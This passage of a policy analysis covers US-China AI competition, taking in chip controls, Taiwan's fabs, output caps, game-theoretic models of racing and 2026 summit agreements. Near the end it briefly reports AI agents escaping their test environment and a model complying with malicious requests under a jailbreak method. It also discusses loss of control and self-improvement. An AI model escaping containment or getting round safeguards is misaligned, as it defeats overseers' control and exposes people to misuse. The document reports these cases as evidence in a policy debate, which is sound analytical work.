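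The restrictions on phone chips could also affect AI, because a Chinese phone company that cannot get a licence may ask SMIC for a 7-nanometre processor instead and would then compete with Huawei for the same factories. Washington would gain little from this while memory is the bottleneck, and it would have forced another large customer to help pay for SMIC's growth.

US restrictions on TSMC cannot affect the chips and dies already in China, the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Of these, SMIC matters most in the long run. The United States can restrict SMIC only by limiting its tools and materials, and past attempts have left gaps. For example, Patel and colleagues described two SMIC factories joined by a bridge that carries wafers between them on an automated track. One was on the Entity List because it made advanced chips, but the other could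 import many American tools because it officially made older ones.

The same article suggested a much harsher version of the direct product approach, which would require a US licence to sell or service any foreign tool with American content at restricted Chinese factories. It argued that this could immediately stop China from expanding advanced chipmaking and, within six months, leave existing factories severely handicapped or even unable to operate. Chinese factories have stockpiled foreign tools and bought more Chinese ones since that 2024 estimate, so the effect would probably be slower today. The article also acknowledged that the rule would do serious diplomatic damage. TSMC loses only a small part of its business when it refuses Chinese AI orders, but Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would lose some of their largest customers.

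## Taiwan's chip plants and the risk of conflict

American AI now depends on TSMC's plants in Taiwan much more than Chinese AI does. Washington has largely cut Chinese designers off from the advanced chips made there, while American companies still get most of their AI chips from those plants. A war or blockade that stopped production would therefore do the most harm to America, which relies on having more compute than China. Parrack's argument that America can safely slow down depends on that same compute advantage.

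Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Most of the newest American AI processors use TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes, which for now runs only in Taiwan. Some of Nvidia's older Blackwell chips, which use a 4-nanometre process, come from Arizona. Nvidia and AMD also depend on other companies in Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems rely on 150 partners there, and AMD's Helios systems rely on Taiwanese packaging and server companies.

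Most of China's existing compute also comes from chips made by TSMC, but those chips would keep working if TSMC's plants stopped. China's new supply depends increasingly on SMIC.

### What the Arizona plants can replace

TSMC has pledged $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging plants in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Only the first is making chips. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that this plant was increasing its 4-nanometre production and earning a profit. The second plant, which will add 3-nanometre capacity, should start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October earnings call, *台积电法说会* (2026). Chen's July article also reported that the third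 would receive its equipment in September 2027 and that workers had begun preparing the site of the fourth.

Chips made in Arizona haven't freed American companies from relying on Taiwan, because in January 2026 the chips still had to be sent there for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC was then applying for a permit to build its own packaging plant in Arizona. In June, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American firm Amkor to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). The lack of American packaging capacity may be easier to fix than the shortage of wafers, since Amkor and Intel already have suitable packaging methods.

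TSMC's research would be harder to replace. The company develops new processes in Taiwan, whose government does not let it export the most advanced ones. Without Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona site could keep making its current chips, but the company would struggle to develop newer processes.

President Trump has said he expects half of chip manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of his term. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC was building or planning 16 plants in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that America could never match that number (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026). In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, put the number of new plants over the next few years at 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. A new plant takes two to three years to build, so companies have already decided most of what America can produce before 2029. The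 Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the American plants will make much difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage.

The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan signed in January 2026 should speed up construction. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, the United States agreed to limit its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%.

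The deal also gives chipmakers a way to avoid a future tariff on semiconductors. While a company builds a plant in America, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times capacity. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The lower limit after construction gives the company a reason to start another plant.

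The tariff terms are less settled than the investments. In June, Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said of the chip tariff "the later the better", because Washington had yet to confirm the duty-free quotas (CNA, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026). The US Supreme Court had already struck down the reciprocal tariffs in February, and *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心* (應, 2026) reported in November that Washington was preparing replacements under another law. In September, Taiwanese companies were nevertheless planning to invest another $20 billion in the US, mainly in chips and AI servers (Taipei Times, *Taiwan firms plan new US investment*, 2026).

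### The silicon shield

The idea that Taiwan's chips protect it from attack is called the silicon shield. ZDNet Korea's *반도체는 대만의 방패가 될 수 있을까* (2026) traces it to the writer Craig Addison, who argued in 2000 that China would not invade because a war would stop Taiwan's chip production and paralyse the world economy. People who invoke the shield today usually claim both that China holds back because it needs the chips and that the United States would defend Taiwan because America needs them too.

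Cutting China off from TSMC weakens the argument that China's reliance on Taiwan's chips deters it from attacking. A Chinese company that cannot order AI processors from TSMC has no orders to lose if the plants are destroyed. The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent also come from Taiwan, so US measures against smuggling and renting weaken the deterrent further. China would still lose the phone chips and less advanced chips that TSMC may sell it. But Beijing may be giving up on TSMC anyway. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering banning local companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries for advanced chips.

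Restrictions on China do not weaken America's reason to defend Taiwan. America's need for Taiwan's chips has grown along with its AI industry, and only plants elsewhere can reduce it. This puts Taiwan's government in an awkward position, because each plant in Arizona pleases Washington but gives it slightly less reason to defend the island. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, sees some truth in Trump's complaint that Taiwan uses TSMC as leverage to secure American protection. Goldstein (2026) warns of the same dependence from the American side in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, published in Asia Times. Campbell (2026), in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield*, describes Taiwan as betting on drones as well as chips.

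The deterrent effect of Taiwan's chip plants is easy to overrate, because the only evidence for it is that China has not attacked. China also refrained from invading for decades before TSMC made the world's best chips, so something else must have restrained it then and may still.

### Does denial make an attack more likely?

Denial means withholding chips to slow China's AI progress, whatever Beijing decides. Thompson has argued since 2020 that denial carries a military risk. When Washington barred Huawei from TSMC that year, he wrote that one danger was that "the deterrent value of TSMC's operations is diminished". He developed the argument in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* in February 2025.

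Thompson argues that China has less to lose from a war once it no longer depends on TSMC, while the United States has more to lose. He also thinks China has put off any move against Taiwan partly because its relative strength grows every year. But he argues that waiting would become dangerous for China if the United States seemed about to develop AI that gave it a decisive military advantage and China could not get the chips to match it. In January 2026 he added that China could destroy TSMC's plants with missiles, without invading.

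Thompson proposes making China depend on Taiwan again. He would let Chinese companies, including Huawei, manufacture at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best chips. He would also close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools, so that SMIC could not replace TSMC, and subsidise American chip production, including the older types used in cars and appliances. Thompson admits he finds parts of the plan distasteful or even dangerous, and that it would "unleash" Chinese AI.

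The main objection is that Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are political. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Beijing saw unification as part of China's "great rejuvenation" long before advanced language models existed. When Xi Jinping met Trump in May 2026, he called Taiwan the most important issue between their countries and warned of conflict if they mishandled it. The Council adds that if Xi wanted the island for its chip plants, it would make little sense for China to wean its AI industry off them. This is a good argument against the claim that China would invade to seize TSMC, but it doesn't address Thompson's concern that China might want to deprive America of the plants, which it could do without capturing them.

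The cost of a war is a better answer to the first part of his argument. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. In the first year, it would reduce America's output by about 7% and China's by about 17%, or roughly $3 trillion. At $30,000 per H100, all the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026 would cost about $84 billion. AI could be worth far more to China than the price of its chips, but access to TSMC would still be a small part of what China stood to lose. China might also lose the war. In a war game that CSIS published in January 2023, a Chinese invasion failed in most of the 24 runs, with heavy losses on all sides.

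The prospect of enormous losses may not deter a government from war if it expects to become permanently inferior otherwise. Beijing doesn't appear to think it faces this choice now, with its models only months behind, but it could come to think so if recursive self-improvement took off in America while China was short of chips. An American slowdown would reduce that danger if Beijing could see that the slowdown was real. Denying China chips is therefore riskier if America is racing to superintelligence than if it is slowing down.

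Thompson's remedy has also become harder to apply. He plausibly predicted that Huawei would choose TSMC's better processes if it could, but Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 and might also refuse to let Chinese companies depend on TSMC. If the plan did work, Chinese companies could buy large numbers of 3-nanometre AI chips, and the United States would lose much of the compute advantage that makes a slowdown feasible. Tighter controls on chipmaking tools are the one part of his plan that supporters of denial already want.

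### If Taiwan's plants stopped for two years

A blockade could stop TSMC's plants in Taiwan without damaging them, because chip plants need constant power and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. The island stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which was its weakest point in the blockade war games that CSIS published in July 2025. Suppose a blockade or war stops all TSMC's plants in Taiwan for two years.

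Foreign data centres would probably cut off Chinese customers in a war. Based on ChinaTalk's figures for spring 2026, that would leave China with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents and the rest of the world with 18.2 million, ten times as many, mostly owned by American firms. This comparison is rough, and both sides have added chips since.

China's new supply would come from SMIC. SemiAnalysis's upper forecast for Huawei's 2026 production without foreign memory is 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. At that rate, Huawei would add about 460,000 H100-equivalents in two years. McGuire's median forecast for 2027 is two million 910Cs, a rate that would add about 3.1 million H100-equivalents in two years.

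American firms would depend heavily on TSMC's first Arizona plant, which was originally planned to process 20,000 wafers a month. Chiam and colleagues calculated that about 109,000 wafers could yield 700,000 Rubin processors. If Blackwell chips need about as much silicon and the plant made nothing else, it could produce about 1.5 million of them a year. With each chip equivalent to 2.5 H100s, two years of production would add 7.7 million H100-equivalents. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that there is enough packaging capacity outside Taiwan, that South Korea supplies enough memory, and that Apple and other customers give up their share of the plant's output.

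| Compute held outside China relative to China's, after two years | Huawei makes 300,000 chips a year | Huawei makes 2 million chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI chips outside China | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| First Arizona plant makes only AI chips | 11 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The United States would still have far more compute than China in every case, because it would keep the chips it already had. Those chips would become much more valuable. Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, were rising in early 2026 even though TSMC's plants were running at full capacity. In a stoppage, companies would have to choose between serving customers and doing research, and they could not easily replace chips that failed.

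The United States would lose the growth of its lead. With strict controls and no stoppage, Rhodium Group expected the compute gap to reach 12 to 1 in 2027, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. In the worst case in the table, it would fall to 4 to 1. A leading American lab's advantage over its Chinese rival, which Parrack put at 3.5 times when the national ratio was 9 to 1, would shrink proportionally, to about 1.5 times. By his estimate, the lab would then do research only about 1.2 times as fast as its rival, leaving very little room to slow down.

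SMIC's relative position would improve greatly. American Affairs expected China's advanced capacity to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, five times the original plan for TSMC's first Arizona plant, though China's wafers use an older process. Samsung and Intel would still compete with SMIC, but they could not quickly replace TSMC for Nvidia or Google because moving a chip design to another foundry's process takes years.

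SMIC's gains would depend on whether its foreign tools kept working. A war would probably bring sanctions on spare parts and servicing, which could severely hamper SMIC's factories. China would have the same problem if it captured TSMC's plants intact, because their EUV machines come only from ASML. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) ask whether supply-chain chokepoints like this one could deter a war over Taiwan.

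The worst outcome for the American lead may therefore be a long blockade rather than an invasion. A blockade could stop Taiwan's plants while other governments hesitated to cut SMIC off from tools and parts. But Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would reduce Chinese output by about 9% in the first year, and American output by about 3%.

### An agreed cap on chip output

Governments could also reduce the supply of AI chips on purpose, by agreeing with TSMC to limit how many it makes. This might seem a convenient way to slow everyone at once, since TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Inspectors could count wafers at a few large plants more easily than they could monitor how every AI laboratory uses its computers.

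TSMC has already slowed the industry unintentionally, an effect Thompson calls the "TSMC brake". The company's capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as demand for AI took off. By January 2026, its customers' customers were telling Wei that silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC spent $41 billion in 2025 and plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026, but Wei doesn't expect plants started now to increase supply significantly until 2028 and 2029.

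A formal cap on TSMC's output would restrain the United States first, because nearly all its new AI chips come from TSMC, while most Chinese designers can no longer order AI chips there. IFP put the ratio of new American to new Chinese compute in 2026, without exports or smuggling, at 31 to 1. If governments froze TSMC's output of AI compute at its 2026 level and SMIC's output of AI chips then doubled every year, as McGuire's forecast for Huawei implies for 2027, the ratio would fall to about 16 to 1 after one year and 8 to 1 after two. China would match the United States in new compute after about five years.

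SMIC would have strong reasons to expand while its largest competitor was not growing. It would still be short of high-bandwidth memory and good tools, so its output might not double each year. The cap would therefore not give China the lead quickly, but it would favour China more the longer it lasted.

Capping TSMC alone would also send American customers to Samsung and Intel. Samsung has already won some of Tesla's chip programmes, and a guaranteed shortage at TSMC would give other designers a stronger reason to accept the cost of switching. TSMC would resist a cap because it would lose those customers. Its revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Wei said he had no intention of leaving business to others. An agreement would therefore have to cover all advanced foundries. It would also have to limit computing power rather than the number of wafers, because newer processes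 produce more computing power per wafer.

Even a cap on every foundry's output would take effect slowly. Chips already installed would remain in use, and companies could move some of them from serving customers to research. Better algorithms account for most of AI's recent progress, and a cap on new chips would slow algorithmic progress only by limiting experiments. A cap on research compute would slow American labs much sooner.

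If Beijing agreed to let inspectors into SMIC, a cap could slow both countries. Negotiators could also give Chinese companies a share of TSMC's limited output in exchange for a limit on SMIC's. That would restore some of China's dependence on Taiwan, as Thompson wants. But either Beijing would have to accept a permanent disadvantage or Washington would have to accept a smaller lead.

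## What each side gains by racing or slowing

A slowdown that includes China requires both governments to prefer it to racing. The objection's fourth premise is that China would not choose to slow down, and its fifth is that losing the lead would be worse than the danger a slowdown reduces. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help test both premises.

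### Two versions of the race

Suppose each country either races, developing AI at full speed, or slows down. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Racing gets the United States 4 instead of 3 if China slows, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a government certain its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

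Racing alone is worth 4 only if the winner can control the AI it builds. An uncontrolled AI would harm its builder too, which might lower the value of racing alone to, say, 2.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country does best by copying the other. Mutual slowing is stable because a country that broke away would drop from 3 to 2, and mutual racing is stable because a country that slowed alone would drop from 1 to 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to slow. If Washington thinks Beijing will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is therefore better if p is more than one half.

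A government is in the assurance game if it values racing alone at less than 3, which it can do without expecting disaster. If losing control of AI is as bad as slowing alone, which is worth 0, a chance of losing control above one in four is enough to lower the value of racing alone below 3. If losing control is far worse, say −96, any chance above 1% is enough.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formally models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, rather than making a yes-or-no choice. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then avoids disaster with probability s. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, to 1, where it considers that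 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by an amount Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a safe victory with probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability s. That outcome is worth 1 − e to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams and the follower's own safe victory is worth 1. The follower gains nothing by cutting safety if s is at most Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to cut. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.4.

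A larger lead therefore allows more caution, as Amodei assumes when he proposes using part of the American lead for safety. Anthropic makes a similar argument without the mathematics. It expects that if Chinese labs were close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to skip safety work, and governments would hesitate to restrain those companies. But less hostility also allows more caution, and export controls probably increase hostility as well as the lead.

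Another result of the model is that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so openness may not calm the race. However, this result concerns information about a rival's capabilities, not about whether the rival is keeping a promise to slow down.

Governments would also face the choice more than once. They could slow for a few months, see what the other side did and resume racing if it cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that cheats gains 1 in the round before the other notices, then loses 2 in every later round. Mutual slowing can therefore last if both sides think each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But they would need a way to detect cheating, and recursive self-improvement could turn a few months of cheating into a permanent lead, leaving the other side unable to punish it.

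### How Washington sees the race

American officials mostly talk as if they were in the prisoner's dilemma. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in mid-September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted both remarks from Reuters. Johnson's argument applies to the United States slowing alone, which is its worst outcome in both tables, but not to both countries slowing together.

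President Trump went further that month, dismissing existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If he meant it, he was not in a prisoner's dilemma either. Someone who sees no danger has no reason to prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing, so even a perfectly enforced treaty would not appeal to him. By November he was saying he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave America far behind, which suggests he now sees some value in a joint arrangement.

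Bessent's position changed less. On November 20 he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was worried about how a rival might use AI, not about America losing control of its own.

Qi reported that Amodei told CBS the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. A player in an assurance game faces the same dilemma when it doubts that the other side will cooperate.

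### How Beijing sees the race

China's leaders describe the danger in terms that would fit the assurance game. In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September Xi had proposed that they jointly guard against the misuse of AI. Amodei thinks AI also threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, which would give Beijing another reason to want such cooperation.

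Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and several Chinese colleagues joined Yoshua Bengio and other foreign researchers in signing a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such a rule would restrain recursive self-improvement, as Amodei's proposed wait is meant to.

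But Beijing reacted coldly when Americans proposed to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interests, and called for open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown.

The experts whom Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times saw both the call to slow down and the refusal to stop as ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Players in a prisoner's dilemma would behave the same way. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

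These experts work on trade and telecoms, not AI safety. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, but two months later Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Still, Beijing would have reason to be wary even if every American safety argument were sincere, because a country that is ahead usually has more to gain from a freeze than its rival.

Beijing's friendlier statements may serve other purposes too. After Trump's visit in May, CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that China was trying to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. In September China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). A government could say this because it fears AI, wants chips, or both.

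Beijing's public position therefore fits an assurance game in which it thinks Washington is unlikely to slow down. If so, for now racing is Beijing's best choice and premise 4 is true. Beijing might still accept some agreements.

### Is China racing for general AI?

Americans who fear a Chinese lead often assume that China is racing towards general AI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Others think the Chinese state mainly wants its industries, government and households to use AI widely. Which view is right affects both premises, because a government that cares most about use would lose less from slower progress at the frontier.

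Some of China's leading companies are aiming for general AI. Liang Wenfeng has described it as DeepSeek's goal, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu presented superintelligence as Alibaba's ultimate aim. Anthropic believes that the Communist Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power", and points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. That spending shows that China wants a strong industry, but it would make sense even without a race to superintelligence.

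Official policy puts more emphasis on using AI. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Xi praised innovations that had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries" when he spoke to Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that Beijing gives high priority to bringing AI into the economy and the state.

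Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 is stronger evidence, because it meant giving up powerful chips. A government that expected superintelligence within two years and wanted to build it first would probably have accepted them. Even holding out for better chips would be a strange risk with so little time left.

Chinese companies' ambitions can differ from the state's priorities. While Beijing was discouraging chip imports, companies rented large numbers of chips abroad and used them to train near-frontier models. The state could also change its mind quickly. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun.

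The Chinese state seems to be aiming for wide use of AI and self-reliance, while several Chinese companies are competing to build general AI. This weakens the claim that Beijing would respond to an American slowdown with an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first. But Chinese companies could still catch up without such an effort.

### What the two leaders agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, a Fudan University commentary, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), argued that the visit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the newly announced channels for dialogue would achieve.

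In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the ordinary term "AI" for the same two measures.

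Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On November 11 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

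The November agreements are less certain, because the public knows of them mainly from American officials. According to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work.

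| Agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September) | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | The same |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Good to have, but undefined | No mention of guardrails; Xi wants AI kept under human control |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | No major operation without a human | No mention of a military agreement |

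Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", listed after farm products and energy. The military agreement resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, covering all major military operations, but China has not publicly confirmed it.

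None of these agreements limits the speed of AI development. The incident channel would help after something has gone wrong. The military agreement restricts what armed forces do with AI, not how capable it becomes. "Minimum guardrails" could in theory include a limit on speed, but Trump said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology.

The agreements may still help build trust. In an assurance game, each side is more likely to slow down if it thinks the other will too, and officials who meet regularly can at least explain what they fear. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its new restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again at the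 G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Why a country that is behind might refuse

The tables above treat the two countries as equals, but China's models are several months behind and its companies have far less compute. A freeze would preserve both gaps. China would gain from a freeze only if it feared the technology itself or expected to fall further behind without one.

Suppose mutual slowing is worth 2.5 to China instead of 3, because China would remain in second place, and the other payoffs in the assurance game stay the same. Beijing would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that Washington would slow, instead of more than half sure, before slowing became its better choice. If mutual slowing were worth less than 2, racing would be China's better choice whatever Washington did.

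Pacing has a similar drawback for China. If both countries developed AI at half speed, the gap between their models' abilities would stay about the same, but China would take twice as long to reach today's American frontier. Chinese negotiators might therefore ask for a slowdown that restrains the United States more, while the Americans would want one that preserves their lead.

China's interest in a freeze also depends on when someone proposes it. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the compute gap doubles by 2027, and a Chinese leader who expected that would have a good reason to accept a freeze before then. But if China's chip production succeeds, the gap could be smaller by 2030 than it is now. A government confident in its chipmakers would rather endure a bad year or two than accept a freeze when it is furthest behind. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips over imports suggests it has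 this confidence, though it may be misplaced.

The United States has the opposite incentives. If Washington expects its lead to grow, a freeze would mean giving up part of that growth. A freeze is attractive if it expects the lead to shrink, but China then has less reason to agree. Forecasts of the compute gap alone therefore won't get the two governments to agree on a freeze. Both would have to fear the technology enough to give up some advantage, unless one offered the other something in return.

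### How bad would losing the lead be?

Anthropic answers with two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, the best models are all American and 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and China doesn't match them until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, and the size of their lead deters aggression and gives Washington more influence over Beijing.

In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them across its economy and armed forces faster than democracies do, and its hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the developing world, which give Beijing influence there.

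In the bad scenario, the United States still has slightly better models, with about the same lead as in mid-2026. The harm comes mostly from China using AI well and selling it widely. The scenario is therefore a better argument for faster adoption, stronger cyber defences and tighter controls than for refusing to give up a few months of the US lead.

Anthropic also gives reasons to fear a China that is actually ahead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could replace them. A government that controlled a new military capability could use it within weeks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger of automated repression doesn't depend on the company's motives.

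Chinese labs' safety practices are another concern. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse more than loss of control. American labs do not have a safe record either, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July.

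Bauschard considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He objects that "lead" is undefined, since one country can have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or AI in more factories. He would judge how much a lead matters by whether it works outside benchmarks, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether it would outlast the next model release. A higher place on a leaderboard would not pass that test, but a system that could attack American weapons in ways the United States could neither detect nor stop would.

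He also says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. This criticism is less convincing, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI and that they could keep control and use it to dominate democracies.

Bauschard's best point is that a large American lead has dangers too. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that raised the same concern about Taiwan as Thompson did and also raised the possibility that Beijing would try to disrupt American AI projects. Anthropic's good scenario assumes that China would instead accept being one to two years behind.

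A Chinese lead of a few months in chatbots and coding tools would be a commercial setback for the United States, but the US would still have several times China's compute to help it recover. The same lead could be disastrous once AI does most of the research on its successors. So Premise 5 is a weak objection to mild pacing today, but a much stronger one to a long pause just before AI reaches that stage.

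Whether it holds also depends on how much danger American racing adds. Suppose losing control of AI is worth −96, as in the earlier example, which makes it 25 times as bad as losing the race. If China races, the United States gains only 1 by racing as well. If racing raised the chance of losing control by more than about one percentage point, the United States would do better to slow down alone. Someone who thinks American racing adds only a tenth of a percentage point should still favor racing, even if they agree about everything else.

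But if a Chinese lab reached the same level of capability a few months later with weaker safeguards, an American slowdown would have delayed the danger without reducing it. The delay would lower the chance of disaster only if researchers used it to find better safeguards and Chinese labs adopted them too.

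## Using chip restrictions to bargain with China

The United States could give Beijing a reason to slow AI development by threatening or easing chip restrictions. This approach depends on Beijing changing its policy, whereas denying China chips works whatever Beijing decides.

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the same distinction for war in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can seize a hill by brute force without the enemy's consent, but threatening to bomb a city unless the enemy withdraws is coercion, which succeeds only if the enemy chooses to withdraw. Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with an assurance, because people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to give in. To bargain with chip restrictions, Washington therefore needs a clear demand, a believable threat and a believable promise to ease the restrictions if China complies.

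Using chip controls to hold China back conflicts with using them as bargaining pressure. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, China's payoff was one point higher for racing than for slowing down. Suppose chip controls reduce China's payoff by two points. If they stay in force whatever China does, they reduce the payoff for both choices, and racing is still better by one point. If Washington lifts them when China slows down, slowing down becomes better by one point, but Washington gives up the delay that the controls were causing.

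Permanent controls can still influence Beijing if they hurt China more when it races than when it slows down. If they lower China's payoff by two points when it races but only half a point when it slows, they make slowing the better choice without any US concession. Such a difference is plausible because a country needs fewer chips once it has agreed to limit training.

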